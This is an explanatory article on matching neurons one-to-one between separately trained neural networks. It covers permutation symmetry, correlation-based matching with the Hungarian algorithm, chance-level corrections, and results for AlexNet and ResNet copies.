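# Matching neurons one-to-one between neural networks: the permutation-matrix model and its limits

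## Neurons, activations and why their order is arbitrary

An artificial neural network computes its output in stages called layers. A layer takes in a list of numbers, forms several weighted sums of them, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to each result separately. Common choices for this function are ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero, and tanh, an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. A weighted sum together with its nonlinearity is called a neuron, or unit, and its output for a particular input is its activation. Training starts from random weights and adjusts them in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples.

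Two training runs with different random starts end at different weights, yet often perform about equally well. In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four copies of an image classifier from different random starts. Each copy ranked the correct label first for between 58.65% and 58.84% of the validation photographs in ImageNet, a large labeled collection. Such networks may contain much the same neurons in different positions. The permutation-matrix model expresses this idea mathematically by assuming that one network's activations, once reordered, should predict the other's.

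The permutation-matrix model works on an activation matrix X, which records the activations of the n neurons in one layer for M inputs to the network. Each of the M rows holds the whole layer's response to one input, and each of the n columns holds one neuron's responses to all the inputs. In a convolutional layer, which applies the same weights at every position of an image, a whole channel counts as one neuron, and every position in every image supplies its own row. A permutation matrix P is a square matrix of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and each column. Multiplying X by P on the right gives XP, which has the same columns as X in another order.

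### What "the same representation" can mean

Researchers often ask whether two networks have learned the same representation, which can mean at least three things. In the strictest sense, the networks have the same neurons, so reordering the neurons in one activation matrix gives the other, at least approximately. In a looser sense, their neurons span the same subspace, so each neuron in one network is a weighted combination of neurons in the other, but no individual neuron has to appear in both. Li and colleagues counted both cases as "convergent learning". In the third sense, the networks compute the same function from input to output, regardless of their hidden layers.

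The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) makes the first two readings precise by specifying a set of allowed transformations. Two activation matrices are equivalent if some transformation in the set turns one into the other. Every permutation is a rotation (in the broad sense that includes reflections), and every rotation is an invertible linear map, so matrices that match under permutations also match under rotations and invertible linear maps.

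Computing the same function does not fit on this scale, because it neither implies a match in one hidden layer nor follows from one. Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show this in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*. They trained two-neuron ReLU networks on XOR, the task of reporting whether exactly one of two binary inputs is 1, and obtained six distinct solutions in two families. In wider networks, they measured how similar the activation vectors of different inputs were to each other, then compared these patterns of similarity between networks. Some pairs of networks computed exactly the same function although their patterns were nearly uncorrelated, while other pairs computed different functions although their patterns were highly correlated.

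### Reordering neurons leaves the function unchanged

Write the inputs as the rows of a table A. Let W hold the incoming weights of a hidden layer, one column per neuron, and let b hold the biases. Let V hold the outgoing weights, one row per neuron. With σ for the nonlinearity, the layer and the output after it are

X = σ(AW + b), Y = XV + c.

To reorder the neurons along with their weights, we replace W with WP, b with bP and V with PᵀV, where Pᵀ is the transpose of P and undoes its reordering. The sums entering the nonlinearity become (AW + b)P. Because σ treats every coordinate alike, reordering before or after it gives the same result, so the new activation matrix is σ((AW + b)P) = σ(AW + b)P = XP. The output is still XP·PᵀV + c = XV + c. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) identifies swapping the order of σ and P as the key step, and it holds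 for any nonlinearity that acts on each neuron in the same way.

The smallest interesting case has two neurons. Let the incoming weights be 1 and −1, the outgoing weights 1 and −1, and all biases zero. The network computes

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x,

since the first neuron carries the positive inputs and the second the negative ones. Swapping the two neurons gives incoming weights −1 and 1 and outgoing weights −1 and 1, and therefore −ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x), which is again x.

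| Input x | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Copy's neuron 1 | Copy's neuron 2 | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All four weights have changed sign, and each neuron looks quite different from the neuron with the same number in the copy. Applying the permutation matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), which swaps the two neurons, removes the whole difference.

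A layer of n neurons has n! = n × (n − 1) × … × 1 orderings, and if no two neurons are identical, each ordering is a different setting of the weights. The first layer of the image classifier that Li and colleagues used has 96 channels, which gives about 10^150 equivalent settings. In deeper networks, the counts for the hidden layers are multiplied together. Each hidden layer can have its own permutation, as long as the weights between two layers are reordered to match both layers (Sharma, Kwok and colleagues, 2024, *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation*). Only the network's inputs and final outputs must stay in place, because their positions have a fixed meaning.

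Training favors no particular ordering of neurons, because the random starting weights favor no position and the usual training rules treat all positions alike. Even Adam, a popular rule that gives each weight its own step size, treats them alike. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, notes that reordering the coordinates at the start reorders Adam's whole path in the same way and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Which neuron lands in position 17 is therefore an accident of the random start, and comparing neuron 17 across two runs is no better than comparing two neurons picked at random.

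### Rescaling, sign flips and some less tidy cases

Other changes besides reordering also leave the network's function the same. Multiplying the input of ReLU by a positive number α multiplies its output by α, so multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by α and dividing its outgoing weights by α changes nothing downstream. In the two-unit network, (1/5)·ReLU(5x) can replace ReLU(x), though the neuron's activation is then five times as large. Because tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), the signs of a tanh neuron's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights can be flipped together. Each neuron has two possible signs, so a layer of n tanh neurons has 2ⁿ·n! equivalent settings when orderings are included (*Symmetry Breaking in Neuroevolution*, 2011), which is more than 3.7 billion for ten neurons.

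*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) reviews proofs that, under known conditions, two tanh networks with the same function must have the same weights except for reorderings and sign flips. Two ReLU networks with the same function can differ in other ways. A neuron whose weighted sum is never positive always outputs zero, and many changes to its weights have no effect. A neuron can also have an exact duplicate, with the outgoing weight split between the two.

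Theiss and colleagues list further cases, including one that the two-unit network can illustrate. For any number z, ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. Setting z = x + 5 and subtracting 5 at the output gives another two-neuron network that computes f(x) = x. On the four inputs of the table, its first neuron has activations 3, 4, 6 and 7, and its second is always 0. No reordering or rescaling of the original neurons produces these columns, so a comparison of the two networks' neurons would fail even though the networks agree on every input. Networks that compute the same function therefore don't necessarily have the same neurons, though how often trained networks differ in this way is an empirical question.

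### Why rotations are different

A rotation keeps all distances and angles between activation vectors, but in most layers it is not as harmless as a reordering. Before the ReLU, the two neurons of the example hold the pair (x, −x). Rotating this pair by 45 degrees gives (√2·x, 0). ReLU then maps every negative x to (0, 0), so the inputs −1 and −2 produce identical activations and no choice of outgoing weights can give them different outputs.

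We can instead rotate the activations after the ReLU and undo the rotation in the next layer. But the rotated coordinates will usually include negative numbers, which no ReLU neuron can output, so this gives a new description of the old layer rather than another network of the same kind.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which invertible linear maps one can apply before a nonlinearity and undo after it. For ReLU, these are permutations combined with positive rescalings. For the sigmoid, they are permutations alone, and with no nonlinearity, they are all invertible maps. The researchers also compared random rotations with random reorderings and rescalings on a small image network with about 87% accuracy. They transformed the weights of one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained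 the later layers for 50 passes through the data. The rotations lowered accuracy significantly more than the reorderings with rescaling. This is good evidence that the individual neurons of such a layer are a natural unit of comparison, although the experiment did not test whether a second training run would find the same ones.

Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, have both kinds of coordinates. Their feed-forward layers contain neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* that with GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, these neurons allow only reorderings. The residual stream is a running sum of vectors that connects the layers. Each layer takes its input from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. No nonlinearity acts on the stream's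 coordinates one by one. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) concluded in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that rotating the stream, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. They say the stream has no "privileged basis", meaning that the architecture doesn't single out any set of directions. A coordinate of the residual stream is therefore better called a direction than a neuron.

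The normalization steps complicate this, because they rescale the stream's vectors and then usually multiply each coordinate by a learned factor, or gain. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if one leaves distinct gains in place, RMSNorm allows only reorderings and individual sign flips. The older LayerNorm allows reorderings and one sign flip of the whole stream. Multiplying the gains into the neighboring weight matrices restores the full freedom to rotate without changing the network's function. Whether a permutation is too narrow a model for the residual stream therefore depends partly on how one writes the network down.

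Trained coordinates can also stand out where the architecture gives them no special role. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, studied a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates in its residual stream. When the normalization had a single shared gain, randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss by less than a change of random seed would. Yet in a typical layer of the standard model, 20 to 60 coordinates took extreme values, which should not happen in a randomly oriented stream. They tentatively attributed this to the Adam optimizer. Singh's later analysis supports that explanation, since Adam's path depends on the choice of axes, unlike that of plain gradient descent. The axes of a trained residual stream may therefore carry some information, even though the function does not depend on them.

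### Comparing two neurons

To look for a neuron's counterpart in another network, one needs a measure of how alike two neurons are. The usual choice is correlation. Take the two columns of activations, u and v, over the same inputs, and compute

r = mean[(u − mean(u)) × (v − mean(v))] / (sd(u) × sd(v)),

where sd is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it equals 1 when one neuron's activation is a positive multiple of the other's plus a constant. Correlation therefore ignores the arbitrary scale of a ReLU neuron, which is why Li and colleagues chose it. It does not ignore sign, so a tanh neuron and its flipped copy have r = −1. On the four inputs of the table, neuron 1 of the two-unit network has a correlation of about −0.82 with neuron 1 of the copy, and exactly 1 with neuron 2.

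A high correlation between two neurons shows that they respond alike, but not what they respond to. A feature is a recognizable property of the input, such as a curve or a dog's snout, and many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated features. One proposed explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons, so that each neuron takes part in several. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced superposition in small networks that had to compress many features into a few dimensions. When the features were often active together, the network kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. When each was rarely active, it stored extra features along overlapping directions, which caused some interference between them.

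Polysemantic neurons are weak evidence of superposition. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that two features can occupy perpendicular directions, without superposition, and still produce polysemantic neurons if those directions lie at an angle to the neuron axes. Both superposition and this angled arrangement can differ between training runs, which matters for any method that pairs neurons.

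The symmetry guarantees that every network has n! equivalent orderings per layer, but it does not imply that a second training run will arrive at one of them, or even near one. In 2015, Li and colleagues asked how closely the neurons of one trained network can be aligned with those of another if they may be reordered freely.

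## The permutation matrix as a predictor, and how the best one is found

Li and colleagues describe one-to-one matching as a model that predicts one network's activations from another's. Suppose the same M inputs go through two networks, and let X and Y hold the activations of corresponding layers with n neurons each. The model predicts Y as XP, where P is a permutation matrix, so it predicts each neuron in the second network by copying the activations of one neuron in the first, and uses every neuron in the first exactly once.

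To fit the model, we look for the permutation matrix with the smallest squared error,

min over P of ‖Y − XP‖²,

where ‖·‖² stands for the sum of the squares of all entries. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call the square root of this minimum the one-to-one matching distance. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, reach the same expression from ordinary least-squares regression by requiring the matrix of coefficients to be a permutation matrix. That is a severe restriction. An unrestricted regression between two layers of 4,096 neurons would have almost 17 million adjustable coefficients, whereas here the only freedom is in who copies whom.

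### From squared error to correlation

Suppose P pairs neuron j of the second network with neuron π(j) of the first. Column j of XP is then x_π(j), and the error splits into one term per pair:

‖Y − XP‖² = Σ ‖y_j − x_π(j)‖² = Σ ‖y_j‖² + Σ ‖x_π(j)‖² − 2 Σ x_π(j)·y_j.

The first sum on the right does not involve P, and the second is the same for every P because it includes each neuron of the first network once, whatever the order. Minimizing the squared error therefore means maximizing the last sum, which adds up the inner products of the paired columns.

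Suppose we shift each column to mean 0 and scale it to length 1. The inner product of two columns is then their correlation r, so the total error becomes 2n − 2Σr. The permutation with the smallest error is therefore the one with the largest summed correlation, the quantity Li and colleagues maximize.

Without this standardization, the best permutation can be quite different. The inner product of two raw columns equals M times the product of their means, plus M times r times the product of their standard deviations. Even if no neuron in one network correlated with any neuron in the other, the sum of raw inner products would be largest when both layers were ranked by mean activation and neurons of equal rank were paired. Ainsworth and colleagues nevertheless used raw inner products to merge the weights of two networks, and found that correlations worked equally well for that purpose. Correlation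 is the safer choice for deciding whether two neurons respond alike.

### What a correlation is worth as a prediction

If two standardized neurons have correlation r, predicting one by copying the other gives a squared error of 1 + 1 − 2r = 2 − 2r. The natural baseline is to predict the neuron's mean for every input. After centering, the mean is zero, so the baseline's error is the squared length of the neuron's column, which is 1. Copying therefore beats predicting the mean only if 2 − 2r < 1, or r > 0.5.

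Li and colleagues count a neuron as unmatched if its correlation stays below 0.5. They call this threshold "modest" and do not derive it from prediction error, so its agreement with the break-even point may be a coincidence. Their counts can still be read as the number of neurons that the permutation model predicts worse than a constant would.

A neuron with r = 0.3 carries some information about its partner, but it falls below the break-even point because copying it also copies its own fluctuations, most of which are unrelated to the partner. We can reduce the error these fluctuations add by multiplying the copied column by a fitted number a. The total error is then 1 − 2ar + a², which is smallest at a = r, where it equals 1 − r².

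| Correlation r | Error when copying, 2 − 2r | Error with a fitted scale, 1 − r² |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 1.70 | 0.98 |
| 0.30 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

With a fitted scale, predicting a neuron from its match gives a lower error than predicting its mean whenever the two neurons have a nonzero correlation, at least on the inputs used for fitting. A fitted scale below 1 shrinks the prediction because the neurons differ in ways other than scale. The fitted scale has little to do with the rescaling symmetry of ReLU neurons, which doesn't affect correlation.

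Fitting the scale can also change which permutation is best, because the goal is now to maximize the sum of r² rather than the sum of r. Suppose each network has two neurons, and one way of pairing them gives correlations of 0.9 and 0.2 while the other gives 0.6 and 0.6. The second pairing has the larger sum of r (1.2 versus 1.1), but the first has the larger sum of r² (0.85 versus 0.72). The two criteria hardly differ for strong matches, as the last rows of the table suggest, and they differ mostly for neurons that have no good partner.

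### Three neurons by hand

The following invented table gives the correlations between three neurons of one network (A1 to A3) and three neurons of another (B1 to B3).

| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.25 |

The simplest procedure pairs each neuron of the first network with its most similar neuron in the second. Graph theorists call the result a semi-matching. Here A1 and A2 both pair with B1, A3 pairs with B2, and B3 has no partner. The average correlation is (0.95 + 0.90 + 0.60)/3, or about 0.82.

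A one-to-one matching must give A1 and A2 different partners. Of the six possible matchings, the best pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B3 and A3 with B2. Its correlations sum to 0.95 + 0.15 + 0.60 = 1.70, an average of about 0.57. The second-best matching pairs A2 with B1 and totals 1.60. The best matching therefore gives A2 a partner with a correlation of only 0.15, even though A2 has a correlation of 0.90 with B1. This is because A1's correlation with B1 is slightly higher, and A2's correlation drops less than A1's would when it is paired with a different neuron.

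The three pairs have prediction errors of 0.10, 0.80 and 1.70. The total of 2.60 is lower than the 3.00 from predicting each neuron's mean, but nearly two thirds of it comes from a single pair. The second network does have a neuron similar to A2, although the correlation of 0.15 in that pair might suggest otherwise. A1 and A2 are near-duplicates. They have correlations of 0.95 and 0.90 with the same neuron in the second network, so their correlation with each other must be at least 0.72.

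As Li and colleagues note, a semi-matching never has a lower total than the best one-to-one matching, since it maximizes the same sum with fewer constraints. However, its result depends on direction. If each B neuron is matched to its best A neuron instead, B1, B2 and B3 are matched to A1, A3 and A3, and the average falls from 0.82 to 0.60. This direction is the relevant one for predicting Y from X, because it finds the best single predictor for each neuron of the second network. B3 has no good predictor under either procedure.

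*Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses a more selective rule, which keeps a pair only if each neuron is the other's most similar neuron. In the example, this keeps A1 with B1 and A3 with B2, and leaves A2 and B3 without partners. The rule avoids the meaningless pair at 0.15, but it also discards the resemblance between A2 and B1. The remaining pairs average 0.78, but this average excludes the unmatched neurons, so it should not be used to describe the whole layer.

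### Searching through n! permutations

Checking six matchings takes a minute, but a layer of 4,096 neurons, the width of two fully connected layers in Li and colleagues' networks, has about 10^13,020 possible matchings. Taking the highest correlation in the table first, then the highest among the remaining neurons, and so on, is faster but doesn't always find the best matching. It works for the three neurons above, but in the earlier case of two pairings it would take the 0.9 first, which leaves only the 0.2, for a total of 1.1 when 1.2 was possible.

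An exact search is possible because the total is a sum over pairs, and each pair's score does not depend on how the other neurons are paired. Finding the best one-to-one pairing from a table of such scores is the assignment problem in operations research, usually presented as assigning workers to jobs. Harold Kuhn published a fast method in 1955 and named it the Hungarian algorithm after the mathematicians whose work he built on. For n neurons, modern versions need a number of steps proportional to n³. With 4,096 neurons, n³ is roughly 70 billion, which an ordinary computer can manage.

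The algorithm assigns a number to every row and every column so that no entry in the table exceeds the sum of its row's and column's numbers. A one-to-one matching uses each row and each column once, so its total cannot exceed the sum of all these numbers. For the three-neuron table, we can choose 0.20, 0.15 and 0.50 for the rows and 0.75, 0.10 and 0 for the columns. All nine entries are within this limit; for example, the entry for A2 and B1 is 0.90, which equals 0.15 + 0.75. The six numbers add up to 1.70, which is also the total of the matching found above, so that matching is optimal.

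In general, the algorithm starts with crude limits and no pairs. It pairs neurons only at entries that equal their limit, rearranging earlier pairs if that makes room for another. When it can't add another pair, it shifts the row and column numbers until a new entry reaches its limit. Once every neuron has a partner, the total equals the bound, which proves the matching is the best.

Li and colleagues instead name the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which finds as many pairs as possible without regard to their scores. With a full table of correlations, any permutation would count as a solution. The problem they describe, maximizing the summed correlation, needs a weighted method such as Kuhn's.

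Ainsworth and colleagues point out two practical advantages of matching activations. One pass through the data is enough to compute all the scores, and each layer is a separate assignment problem, so the choice of P in one layer doesn't constrain the choice in the next.

### Why allowing fractions does not help

Another way to find the optimum is to search a larger set of candidates, the doubly stochastic matrices. These have no negative entries, and each row and column adds up to 1. Permutation matrices are the special case in which every entry is 0 or 1. In the larger set, a neuron's weight can be divided between partners, for example half to one and half to another. The set is a continuous region with flat sides, and maximizing the sum of the entries D_ij times the correlations r_ij over it is a linear program, which standard software can solve.

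The best score can always be reached without fractional entries, which would be useless for a one-to-one matching. By the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem, every doubly stochastic matrix is a weighted average of permutation matrices. Because the score is linear, the doubly stochastic matrix's score is the same weighted average of their scores, so at least one of those permutation matrices scores at least as well.

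In the three-neuron example, A1 and A2 could each give half their weight to B1 and half to B3, while A3 keeps B2. This matrix is the average of the best and second-best matchings, so its score is (1.70 + 1.60)/2 = 1.65, which is below the best matching's 1.70. Khosla and Williams explain the result with a warehouse analogy: if each sender holds one unit of goods and each receiver needs one unit, splitting shipments never lowers the minimum delivery cost. A fractional matrix can tie with the best permutation only if several permutations share the top score, as happens when a layer contains exact duplicates.

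The argument depends on the linear form of the problem. Minimizing the squared error ‖Y − XP‖² is equivalent to maximizing the summed correlation when P is a permutation matrix, but the two can have different solutions when P may have fractional entries. Suppose two neurons in each network are all noisy versions of the same signal, so that any two of the four have a correlation of 0.6. Predicting a neuron by copying one from the other network gives a squared error of 2 − 1.2 = 0.8. Predicting it with the average of both neurons in that network gives 1 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, because averaging cancels part of the noise. Minimizing the squared error over doubly stochastic matrices would therefore favor the average, so relaxing the linear form is the better choice for researchers who want a permutation.

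### Choices that change the match

The algorithm is guaranteed to find an optimal matching for a given table of scores, but several choices about how to compute those scores can change the result.

Correlation captures only linear similarity. As a check, Li and colleagues repeated their matching with mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, b) log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))],

which measures how far knowledge of one neuron's activation reduces uncertainty about the other's. They estimated the probabilities from 60,000 random samples. Each bin held 5% of a neuron's activations, and an extra bin caught the many values at or near zero that ReLU produces. The outcome was much the same, and seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer did not change.

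The two measures can give different results, however. In the earlier example, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) have a correlation of −0.82. Their mutual information is 1 bit, compared with the 1.5 bits each neuron has with itself, because when one is active, the other is silent. A matching based on mutual information might therefore pair two neurons with opposite responses. Copying one to predict the other would then give an error of about 3.6, far worse than predicting the mean.

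*The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) matches features of multimodal language models by absolute correlation, which counts a strong negative correlation as a match. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) uses signed permutations, whose nonzero entries may be −1. Both approaches suit coordinates whose sign is arbitrary, such as tanh neurons or directions in a residual stream. They don't suit ReLU neurons, whose sign is not arbitrary, so a strong negative correlation between two of them is not a match.

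Researchers must also decide whether to record activations before or after the nonlinearity. Two ReLU neurons whose weighted sums on four inputs are (−4, −1, 1, 2) and (−1, −4, 1, 2) have a correlation of 0.57 before the nonlinearity, but after it both output (0, 0, 1, 2) and the correlation is 1. The neurons differ only in how negative their weighted sums are on the first two inputs, which has no effect on later layers. Values recorded after the nonlinearity therefore better reflect what a layer passes on, and both Li and colleagues and Dravid and colleagues use them. However, a neuron that outputs zero on every input has a standard deviation of zero, so its correlation with any other neuron is undefined, yet a full permutation must still give it a partner.

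The correlation between two neurons also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Two neurons that respond to different things will look alike if those things always occur together. In a collection of dog portraits, for example, a snout detector and a floppy-ear detector might be hard to tell apart. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, compared image networks on 17 sets of pictures that differed from the training data. Early layers stayed closely aligned, but deeper layers diverged more as the pictures became less like the training set. A matching score for a deep layer is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the inputs.

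For convolutional layers, one must also choose which positions in the image supply rows. Li and colleagues used every position, which gives 3,025 rows per photograph in the first layer. Kapoor and colleagues used only the value at the center of each channel, which gives one row per photograph. This takes much less computation and makes the rows closer to independent, but it ignores how a channel responds elsewhere in the image.

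### How good a match can arise by chance

Picking the best of many candidates produces a fairly high correlation even when there is nothing to find. Over M independent inputs, the measured correlation of two unrelated neurons is zero on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√M. The largest of n independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln n). The best of n unrelated candidates therefore has a correlation of roughly

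√(2 ln(n) / M).

For n = 4,096, this is about 0.13 with 1,000 inputs and 0.41 with 100. The formula is slightly inaccurate when there are few inputs. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) derives the bound √(1 − n^(−2/(M−2))), which never exceeds 1 and gives 0.13 and 0.40 in the same two cases. *Gaussian Assignment Process* (Lifshits and Tadevosian, 2021) gives a more precise expression for the expected maximum, which lowers the figures slightly, to 0.12 and 0.37.

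These values apply to a semi-matching, where every neuron chooses freely, but requiring a one-to-one matching barely lowers them. Lifshits and Tadevosian proved that in an n × n table of independent standard normal numbers, the best one-to-one matching also averages about √(2 ln n) per pair when n is large. Even a crude procedure that goes down the rows, giving each the best column still free, reaches this average in the limit, because the maximum depends only weakly on the number of candidates. Halving the candidates from 4,096 to 2,048 lowers √(2 ln n) only from 4.08 to 3.90, and only the last few rows have very few columns to choose from.

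If two neurons have a correlation of 0.41 by chance, copying one to predict the other gives an error of 1.18, so the plain permutation model would still do worse than predicting the mean. Scaling the copy by a fitted factor would lower the error to 0.83, and the match would appear to explain 17% of the neuron's variance. By Zhang's bound, chance correlations can reach 0.5 with about 60 inputs, and at that level even plain copying seems to do as well as predicting the mean.

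The remedy is to choose the partners on one set of inputs and measure their correlations on another. A pair that matched by luck has an expected correlation of zero on the new inputs. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) scores semi-matchings this way, and Kapoor and colleagues average over five such splits of their data. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* reports scores from the same data that trained the networks. Using the same inputs for both steps matters little if M is very large. Dravid and colleagues search among up to two million neurons, but they use about 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), for which the formula gives a chance level of only 0.002.

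That figure assumes independent inputs, but neighboring tokens, like neighboring positions in an image, are far from independent, so the effective M can be much smaller than the number of rows. The formula also assumes roughly normal activations, whereas many neurons are inactive most of the time. In an extreme case, each neuron might be active on only one input out of 1,000. Any two neurons would then have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being active on the same input, which would make them perfectly correlated. Each neuron would therefore correlate perfectly with about four of 4,096 unrelated candidates.

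For real networks, measuring the chance level is therefore better than calculating it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) recommends shuffling which row of X goes with which row of Y and computing the score again, many times over. The recommendation is for similarity scores in general, which can rise with the width of the layers and the number of layers compared, even when the networks have nothing in common. For a matching, one has to solve the assignment problem again after each shuffle, because the search for the best permutation inflates the score.

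Shuffling individual rows also destroys any continuity between them, which makes the chance level look too low for text or video. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* uses activations from 13,383 consecutive time steps of the television series *Friends*. To preserve this continuity, the study slides one model's whole series along the other's, wrapping around at the end, and finds the best matching again at each of 12,044 shifts. The p-value is the share of shifts that do as well as the true alignment.

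Held-out inputs and shuffling both guard against chance matches, but not against similarities unrelated to learning. Two networks with random weights and the same architecture may both contain neurons that respond to bright images, and these neurons would still match on new photographs. Dravid and colleagues therefore also ran their procedure on untrained networks. They found few mutual matches, and the number did not grow systematically with network size.

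Li and colleagues did not use held-out scoring, but chance is an unlikely explanation for correlations near their threshold of 0.5. Their widest convolutional layers have 384 channels, and they used all 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs. Even if each photograph counted as only one independent input, the formula would put the chance level below 0.02.

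## How well one-to-one matching fits trained networks

The best-matched neurons in two trained networks are too similar for chance to explain. But a permutation describes a whole layer well only if most of its neurons match closely, and the proportion that do varies widely between layers, even within a single pair of networks.

### The first comparison, between copies of AlexNet

Li and colleagues based their four networks on AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012 with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. AlexNet's designers had split it across two graphics processors and left out some connections between the halves. Li and colleagues restored these connections so that any grouping of the channels would have to arise in training. The four networks differed only in their random starting weights and were almost equally accurate.

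The researchers ran the ImageNet validation images through two of the networks and looked for a match in the second network for each channel in the first. The table shows the share of channels that had no one-to-one match with a correlation above 0.5.

| Convolutional layer | Channels | No match above 0.5 | Channels with a match (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 80 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 161 |
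| 3 | 384 | 63% | 142 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 31 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 64 |

A correlation of 0.5 is also the point below which copying a channel's match predicts it worse than a constant does. The permutation model falls below that point for about one channel in six in the first layer and more than nine in ten in the fourth. Li and colleagues concluded that a one-to-one mapping is not a sufficient model, particularly for the middle layers. They left open whether the unmatched channels were network-specific or whether one-to-one pairing was too narrow a way to relate the two layers. They write that the first and fifth layers have the highest average correlations, but this fits the counts poorly, since the fifth layer has a larger share of unmatched channels than the second or third.

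The best one-to-one matching and the semi-matching gave most channels the same partner, especially channels with high correlations. Requiring every channel to have a different partner therefore did not worsen the matches for these channels. Where the two procedures disagreed, the one-to-one partner was often much worse. Some channels were therefore poorly matched for the same reason as A2 in the three-neuron example: they had a good counterpart, but the best one-to-one matching assigned it to another channel.

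Some channels match poorly even without the one-to-one constraint. A semi-matching pairs each channel with its best partner, even if other channels have the same partner. In the first layer, the semi-matching correlations ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. A channel whose best correlation is 0.3 has no close counterpart in the other network's layer. Li and colleagues also displayed the image patch that activated each channel most. The patches for the best pairs showed nearly perfect counterparts, while those for the worst pairs had little in common. Matching by mutual information gave much the same results, so the low correlations are unlikely to conceal many strong nonlinear relationships.

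They also found that average activation varied considerably from channel to channel within a network, but that its distribution was almost identical across networks. This does not show that the neurons match, because two layers can have the same distribution of averages even if no channel in one responds to the same images as any channel in the other.

These counts come from one architecture and one pair of networks, and they depend on the threshold. A channel with a best correlation of 0.45 counts as unmatched, just like one with a correlation of zero. To tell whether the weaker matches mean anything, one has to know how high the correlations would be if the two networks' neurons were unrelated.

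### Rotating the axes

Two layers may hold the same information, with the same distances and angles between activation vectors, and still have quite different neurons. Khosla and Williams call this the arbitrary basis hypothesis. Under the alternative, the convergent basis hypothesis, separately trained networks arrive at similar axes and therefore similar neurons. A matching score can distinguish the two hypotheses because it depends on the axes, unlike similarity measures that ignore rotations.

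The test begins with a random rotation matrix Q, drawn so that every rotation is equally likely. Multiplying one network's activation matrix X by Q turns every column into a mixture of all the original neurons. To rotate gradually, Khosla and Williams computed fractional powers of the matrix,

Q^α = exp(α log Q),

where exp and log are the matrix versions of the exponential and the logarithm. At α = 0 nothing changes, at α = 1 the whole rotation applies, and values in between go part of the way. At each step, they found the best matching between XQ^α and the other network's activations Y, and recorded the average correlation.

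The score fell steadily as α increased. Under the arbitrary basis hypothesis it would have stayed roughly level, because the original axes would be no better than a random choice. Khosla and Williams first saw the fall in both early and late layers of copies of ResNet20, a 20-layer convolutional network, trained from different random starts on CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The score also fell when they compared ResNet20 with a different architecture, VGG16, and networks trained on CIFAR10 with networks trained on CIFAR100, which has a hundred classes. For layers of unequal width they used soft matching, which can split a neuron's weight among several partners. When the widths are equal, the soft matching score is the average correlation of the best one-to-one matching.

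An invented example shows why the test works even where matches are poor. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated neurons with equal variance. Each has a correlation of 0.4 with its counterpart in a second network and zero with the other neuron there. The matching score is 0.4, so the permutation model predicts worse than a constant. Rotating the first layer by 45 degrees replaces its two neurons with their sum and difference, each divided by √2, and the best matching then has an average correlation of 0.4/√2, or about 0.28. Rotation preserves the layer's information, so the fall from 0.40 to 0.28 must come from the change of axes. The original axes therefore had something in common with those of the second network, even though neither neuron was a good copy of its partner.

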